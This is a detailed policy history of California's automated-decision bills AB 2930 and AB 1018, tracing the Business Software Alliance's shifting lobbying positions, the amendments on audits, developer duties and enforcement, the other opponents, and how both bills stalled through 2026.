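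The 24 June version moved more of the assessment work to developers. A deployer no longer had to write its own assessment before using a tool if it used the tool as intended, made no substantial modifications, and had the developer's documentation. The developer's assessment still had to analyse discrimination resulting from the deployer's use. The change would have saved employers effort, but it conflicted with BSA's argument that developers generally can't see how customers use their products.

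BSA got some of what it had asked for. Amendments set a 30-day deadline for handing over assessments and exempted them from public records requests. The exemption went further than BSA's request to protect confidential information. But the bill moved away from BSA's position on enforcement by giving the California Privacy Protection Agency a role and letting the Civil Rights Department sue.

Workday also moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of earlier amendments, according to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*. Morse called this "disappointing". He did not name the amendments in his quoted remarks, but they likely included the removal of "controlling factor", since Workday had defended the idea behind it. Workday announced the change on a Thursday between 16 April, when it still supported the bill, and the end of the session on 31 August. Its absence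 from the July list suggests that the announcement came before July.

That absence is weak evidence, because the Senate committee printed lists only of supporters and opponents. The California Nurses Association, a conditional supporter that had asked for amendments, appears on neither list. BSA and Workday may be missing for the same reason. The lists were also incomplete. The July one omits TechNet, although CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024) records it as opposing the bill on the day of the hearing.

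Microsoft's later position is less clear. It had taken no position on AB 331, and Bauer-Kahan said in April 2024 that its support for AB 2930 "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition". CalMatters still lists Microsoft as a supporter, but it also lists Workday, so the entry may date from April. Microsoft may have withdrawn its support, or it may not have written to the Senate. There is no clear evidence that it opposed the bill.

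### BSA's floor alert

On 15 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill 4 to 2. Amendments that day limited it to employment decisions, according to IAPP's *California could pass AI rules, but what do they actually say*. In July, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) had listed housing, health care, private arbitration and voting among the other areas the bill covered.

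The amendments removed BSA's medical scheduling example from the bill. Yet on 27 August, BSA (2024) announced that it opposed AB 2930 unless amended, and sent senators a floor alert asking them to do the same. It had moved from conditional support to conditional opposition, although the bill had become much narrower. BSA still praised Bauer-Kahan's work on high-risk AI. The California Chamber of Commerce also sent a floor alert, but opposed the bill outright.

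BSA said the latest version still wasn't workable and needed to separate the roles of different companies more clearly. Its statement did not mention "substantial factor", and the phrase alone probably does not explain its opposition. Colorado passed a similar law in May that also uses the phrase. In a September presentation to a Colorado task force, BSA (2024) said it appreciated that law's focus on high-risk uses, its separate duties and its enforcement by the Attorney General alone. BSA also asked Colorado for clearer roles, but its praise suggests it could accept the phrase in a law that was otherwise closer to what it wanted.

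Narrowing the bill may also have helped BSA's members less than it seems. It spared companies that sell software for lending or health care, but the bill still covered one area, employment, which is Workday's main business.

The 15 August version had already made the Civil Rights Department the only enforcer, so BSA had gained a single enforcer, though not the Attorney General. The Senate amended the bill again on 28 August, the day after BSA's alert. These amendments updated the definition of an automated decision system and clarified how the bill would interact with other laws, according to the Senate analysis that CalMatters published. The bill kept the term "substantial factor" and the requirement, which BSA had opposed since April, that a company declare under penalty of perjury that it had fixed a violation.

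### Banks, hospitals and civil liberties groups

Many of the other opponents, including banks, insurers and health care organisations, asked for exemptions for their own industries and had little interest in how the bill divided duties between developers and deployers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they generally argued that other laws already regulated them well enough and that the bill would disrupt their work. Existing regulation is a good reason to avoid duplicate paperwork, but it does not mean that regulators already check these companies' software for bias.

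The last Senate analysis still lists the California Bankers Association, the California Hospital Association and several insurance groups among 30 opponents, although the bill stopped covering loans, insurance and medical care on 15 August. That change should have left these groups with much less to object to. They may have objected as employers, or the staff who wrote the analysis may have carried over the groups' earlier positions.

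Google argued that anything illegal without AI should also be illegal with it, and that the bill should not create a separate standard for software. It asked Bauer-Kahan to ban "unlawful" rather than "unjustified" differences in treatment, and the June amendments made that change.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill because it tried to apply one set of standards to government and business decisions in very different areas. The group was not allied with the software companies, and one of its staff had criticised the "controlling factor" text in Workday's model bill. ACLU California Action also opposed AB 2930, but neither committee's analysis gives its reasons. A lawyer at the national ACLU had criticised Workday's model bill because it did not let workers sue, so the California group may have thought AB 2930 too weak.

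### How the bill ended

The Senate never voted on AB 2930. On 31 August, the last day of the session, Senator Tom Umberg, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had it moved to the inactive file, which holds bills without a vote. He did so about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

The official record shows that Umberg asked for the move but not why. Time was short, because the Assembly would still have had to agree to the Senate's changes that night. The bill may also have lacked the votes, or Bauer-Kahan may not have wanted to pass such a reduced version. BSA's alert had reached senators only days earlier, and dozens of other groups were lobbying against the bill, so the alert's effect is impossible to isolate. In September, Fisher Phillips' *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls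 Out in California Legislature* (2024) predicted that a similar bill would return in 2025, and Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor, AB 1018.

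## AB 1018: from welcome to opposition

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 on 20 February 2025, about six months after AB 2930 died in the Senate. It was her third attempt at a law on automated decisions, and its requirements for companies were much more demanding than those of AB 2930. SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity sponsored the bill, championing it alongside her.

### What was new

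AB 2930 was mostly about discrimination, while AB 1018 also dealt with whether a system worked. The April version required developers to do a "performance evaluation" before releasing a system and at least once a year afterwards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision systems* (2025). For each use they approved, developers had to record how accurate and reliable they expected the system to be. They also had to record whether it was likely to affect some groups differently, whether any such difference was necessary, and what alternatives they had considered.

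The committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, gave examples of why accuracy matters. One was a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had used it, and it did well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

The bill also introduced third-party audits, which the committee's staff called "substantial but controversial". Developers had to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the evaluation rules. Deployers had to hire one if their system affected more than about 6,000 people in three years, with the first audit due before 2030. The bill called the auditor's review of a deployer's system an "impact assessment", but BSA used that term for a review that a company does itself.

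AB 1018 also gave people affected by a decision more rights than AB 2930 had. Later versions of AB 2930 let them ask for a different process only if the tool alone made the decision. AB 1018 gave them notice and a chance to opt out beforehand, with some exceptions, and a written explanation within five days afterwards. They then had 30 days to correct their data or appeal. For example, if a landlord's screening system rejected an applicant because of another person's eviction record, the applicant could point out the error, and the landlord would have to reverse the decision if the correct record led to a different result.

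Only the Civil Rights Department could enforce the final version of AB 2930. AB 1018 let the department, the Attorney General, various local government lawyers and, in employment cases, the Labor Commissioner sue for up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025).

### How BSA's position changed

In its first response to the bill, on 24 February, BSA (2025) welcomed Bauer-Kahan's "continued work" and agreed that impact assessments and design evaluations were "critical tools" for reducing bias. But it already thought that the bill's scope was too broad and that it confused the roles of developers and users. The response did not mention audits.

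On 25 March, BSA (2025) sent a letter about AB 1018. BSA's public summary of the letter mentions "insights from the enterprise software sector" but neither support nor opposition. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 on 2 June. The first clear record of BSA's opposition is its statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 24 June (BSA, 2025). It is unclear when BSA decided to oppose the bill, or whether the spring amendments contributed to that decision.

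BSA's tone then hardened quickly. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 11 to 2 on 15 July, and the next day BSA's *CA Should Reverse Course on AB 1018* (2025) urged lawmakers to "stop AB 1018" and rethink it. In August, BSA bought online advertisements against the bill. On 2 September, *BSA Calls on California Senate to Reject AB 1018* (Katzenberger, Difeliciantonio and Mui, 2025) described BSA as "begging lawmakers to throw a wrench" in Bauer-Kahan's plans.

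In the middle of this campaign, on 11 August, BSA (2025) sent the Senate Appropriations Committee its most detailed letter on the bill. The letter is headed "OPPOSE", but in the text BSA opposes the bill "unless it is amended to improve its workability". BSA had taken the same conditional position on AB 2930 a year earlier. But Bauer-Kahan would have had to rewrite most of the bill to meet BSA's conditions, which were new definitions of most of the main terms, no third-party audits, different duties for developers and a single enforcer.

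BSA proposed defining a deployer as an entity "doing business in the Commonwealth" that uses a high-risk system. Virginia, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Kentucky call themselves commonwealths, but California does not. BSA probably copied the definition from a letter about another state's bill. That would be normal for a national trade group that wants similar laws everywhere, but it suggests that BSA did not write all of its proposed amendments for AB 1018.

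### Everyday software

BSA argued in its letter that AB 1018 would cover "even mundane uses of software". The bill applied to decisions that materially affect the "cost, terms, quality, or accessibility" of things such as work, housing and health care. BSA wanted it to cover only decisions that result in the "provision or denial" of something important, as it had in 2024 when it gave the example of appointment scheduling.

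BSA's *Reverse Course on AB 1018* (2025), a blog post of 7 August, used a map app as its main example. It argued that the bill might cover route recommendations because they could affect the "quality" of someone's transportation. The bill did list transportation among essential utilities, but the effect had to be material, and a route that takes four minutes longer would be unlikely to qualify.

BSA's objection to the word "assist" was stronger. The bill covered systems "designed or used to assist or replace" human judgment, without AB 2930's requirement that a tool be a "substantial factor" in the decision. If a recruiter looked at the system's scores only after reading every application, her employer would probably still have had to notify every applicant and offer them an appeal.

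Katzenberger and colleagues noted that Bauer-Kahan had "refuted" BSA's claims that the bill might be costly to enforce and could cover everyday business software. The bill excluded spam filters, calculators, databases and other tools. By August 2026 it also excluded spreadsheets.

The State Water Board raised the spreadsheet question, warning that the definition was vague and could cover "excel workbooks". BSA's *CA Senate Must Reject 1018 Following Approps Vote* (2025) quoted this warning on 29 August but attributed it to "California state agencies". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025) attributes it to the Water Board alone.

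### Audits

As in its letter on SB 53 that month, BSA argued that AI auditing was immature and could expose trade secrets and personal data. It added that auditors' quality would vary because no professional body certified them, and that giving them access to the system itself could create security risks. In its August blog post, BSA also said that common standards might not exist by 2030.

The bill addressed some of these concerns. Developers could redact trade secrets from the documents they gave auditors, and the long lead time gave the industry a chance to develop standards. A legal requirement would also create demand for auditors, which might speed this up. But BSA was right that California would be setting a deadline without knowing whether enough competent auditors would exist by then, and a developer without a completed audit could not offer its system at all.

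BSA wanted internal impact assessments instead. The sepsis tool shows the weakness of relying on these alone, because it had looked accurate in internal tests and outside researchers found the problem. Companies also have an incentive to choose tests on which their tools will do well.

Samantha Gordon of TechEquity called the dispute "a fundamental disagreement about whether or not these tools should face basic scrutiny", according to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. That is a little unfair to BSA, which accepted mandatory assessments by both developers and deployers. The disagreement was more about whether anyone outside the company should check those assessments.

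### What developers can know

In its letter, BSA applied its usual argument, that developers can't see how customers use their products, to the bill's accuracy estimates. The sepsis tool supports this argument. It did well in testing but not in real hospitals, so even a developer's honest evaluation could be misleading.

The bill required developers to evaluate only "developer-approved uses", which it defined as settings in which the developer *intends* customers to use the system for consequential decisions. BSA complained that this forced developers to know the "deployment context", which the customer decides. A company that sells tenant-screening software knows that landlords will use it to screen tenants, and can test it for that. It can't know how each landlord will set the cutoff score, but the bill mostly left observed results to the deployer's audit.

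The harder cases involve general-purpose products. In the blog post, BSA described a chain of five companies. The first builds a general AI model, the second turns it into a development platform, the third uses the platform to build a health care application, the fourth adapts the application to help hospitals decide which patients to treat first, and the fifth is a hospital that adjusts it for its own patients. BSA feared that all five would count as developers. The case for regulating the fourth company is strong because it built a triage tool, but the first company may not know about the hospital at all.

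BSA proposed making coverage depend on a system's intended purpose. If a customer gave a general-purpose product a high-risk purpose, the customer would count as its developer. This would protect the company that made the product but put the legal duties on customers that may know little about how the model works. For example, a small clinic could not easily test a large model for bias without help from the model's maker.

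BSA also wanted developers to look only for "unlawful algorithmic discrimination", whereas the bill covered any "differential effect" on a protected group. BSA's wording would spare companies from documenting differences that have a lawful explanation, but a company usually has to measure a difference before it can tell whether it is lawful.

### Enforcement

As it had with AB 2930, BSA asked for exclusive enforcement by the Attorney General. It also objected to private lawsuits "under existing state laws". Only public bodies could sue under the bill's own enforcement section, but people could still sue under California's civil rights laws, where a company's compliance with AB 1018 would be relevant but not conclusive evidence. Removing those lawsuits would have weakened rights that Californians already had.

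The sponsors' coalition argued that technology "should not be a pass to violate our civil and labor rights". It cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same financial profile. This is a good argument for having a law, but not a response to BSA's question about how many agencies should enforce it. LAist reported that Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who has audited algorithms for discrimination, liked the bill's disclosure rules but doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill.

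### The other opponents

By 8 September, the Senate's list of opponents had 85 entries, including a few duplicates, and its list of supporters had 57. BSA seems to appear twice among the opponents, the second time as the "Business Software Association". Microsoft and Workday, which had supported AB 2930 in April 2024, appear on neither list.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the main business coalition, which objected to the bill's breadth and cost and questioned its workability. TechNet argued in video advertisements that the bill would stifle job growth. Hospitals, Kaiser Permanente and the health software company Epic Systems argued that it would harm patient care. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained of costs outside California. Credit unions and other lenders said that appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting that mortgage companies had hardly used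 for nearly three decades.

On 25 August, 21 small-business owners, whose businesses included a bicycle shop, a scuba company and a café, also wrote to the Senate, arguing that the bill would make AI tools more expensive for them (Wall, Elkins and colleagues, 2025). The letter does not name an organiser, but the Connected Commerce Council, which was also listed as an opponent, hosts it on its website and so probably organised it. Nothing in the letter connects it to BSA. Developers might well have passed on some of their costs, but the signatories did not estimate how much, and the bill would not have covered AI tools that only help with marketing or bookkeeping.

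The Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) opposed the bill unless it was amended to exclude the judicial branch and the developers of its tools. Judges use risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and the council feared losing these tools because their developers, which include universities and nonprofits, might choose not to comply. The council estimated its own costs under the bill at $200 million to $300 million a year.

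Its alert called the pretrial tools "generally accurate". The Assembly committee had cited a ProPublica investigation, which found that the risk tool COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. A tool can be fairly accurate overall and still make this error more often for one group than another.

BSA used the public cost estimates in its own campaign, saying that the bill would cost state agencies "hundreds of millions of dollars". The Senate's analysis did contain figures that large, but it described most of them as "unknown" or "potentially significant". The estimates were also hard to reconcile with a May report from the California Department of Technology, which concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. Bauer-Kahan said the estimates surprised her. Neither the highest cost figures nor the department's claim of zero use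 looks very reliable.

### The September amendments and the pause

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill 5 to 2 on 29 August. On 5 September, the Senate amended it to exclude generative AI systems, add several other exemptions, shorten the time companies had to keep documents, and specify what courts should consider when setting penalties. Amendments also delayed the developer audits until 2030. The developer's performance evaluation became an "impact assessment", the name BSA preferred, and the Senate's summary no longer listed opt-outs or audits for deployers.

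A new "profiling" test was meant to limit the bill to systems that evaluate a person or make predictions about them. BSA's 8 September statement, *AB 1018 Amendments Don't Resolve Concerns* (2025), said the test did "little to narrow that scope". That seems wrong for BSA's own examples. In August, it had worried about statistical software that predicts how many employees a company can hire next year, but such software need not evaluate any individual. Another example, a map app that suggests a route, does not evaluate the driver.

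BSA had a stronger argument when it said that the bill still imposed duties on companies that could not see how customers used their products. The exemption for generative AI would have helped the first company in BSA's chain of five, but not a company selling ordinary statistical software that a customer used to score job applicants.

Craig Albright, BSA's senior vice president for US government relations, told Wu in August that Bauer-Kahan listened to concerns but made no effort to address them. On 12 September, Katzenberger and colleagues quoted him as saying that BSA had been able to negotiate with bill authors in other states but not on this bill. That complaint was overstated by then, because the amendments had met several industry objections, though not BSA's main ones.

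That same day, Bauer-Kahan announced she would hold the bill until 2026 to allow more talks with its opponents and the governor's office. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) quoted her calling this a pause, "not a retreat". Gordon thought the bill could have passed, but said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill it that week than any other AI bill. On 13 September, the Senate moved the bill to the inactive file at Senator Wiener's request, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*.

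The Senate did not vote on AB 1018 in 2025, so Newsom could not have vetoed it that year, although some web pages say he did. BSA's *California Right to Abandon AB 1018* (2025) applauded lawmakers for "abandoning" the bill and said that BSA had "spearheaded opposition" to it, although the Assembly committee had named the California Chamber of Commerce as the leader of the main coalition.

### The bill's return in 2026

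Bauer-Kahan revived a much narrower version of the bill on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended. The table compares the July 2025 version with the August 2026 one, as the Orange County Business Council's (OCBC's) *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) describe it. OCBC still opposed the bill.

| | July 2025 | August 2026 |
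|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duties | Yearly performance evaluation, third-party audit, information for deployers | Instructions and technical information for deployers |
| Audit of deployer's system | Every three years if it affects more than 6,000 people | None |
| Notice after a decision | Within 5 days | Within 30 days, if the outcome is adverse |
| Appeal | After any covered decision | Generally only after an adverse outcome |
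| Who could face a lawsuit | Developers, deployers and auditors | Developers and deployers |

An "adverse outcome" included a denial, as well as much worse prices or terms that were likely to limit someone's access to a service. BSA's "provision or denial" wording would probably leave out those prices and terms.

On 25 August, BSA (2026) also opposed this version, without stating any conditions. The amendments had removed the audits, so BSA now objected mainly that "statistical analysis and data modeling" used to assist people's decisions would trigger disclosures and consumer requests. The amendments had also removed impact assessments, which BSA had supported since 2021, but BSA did not ask in its statement for them to be restored. It also criticised the "troubled approach taken in Colorado", although in 2024 it had praised several parts of that state's law.

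The Senate amended the bill again on 28 August and had it ready for a vote on 30 August, but never voted on it. AB 1018 died when the session ended on 31 August, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

Two related bills that BSA opposed did become law in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), AB 1405, together with SB 813, created a state framework for AI auditors, whose lack of common standards BSA had complained about in 2025. Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September, banning employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. When an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate its output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).
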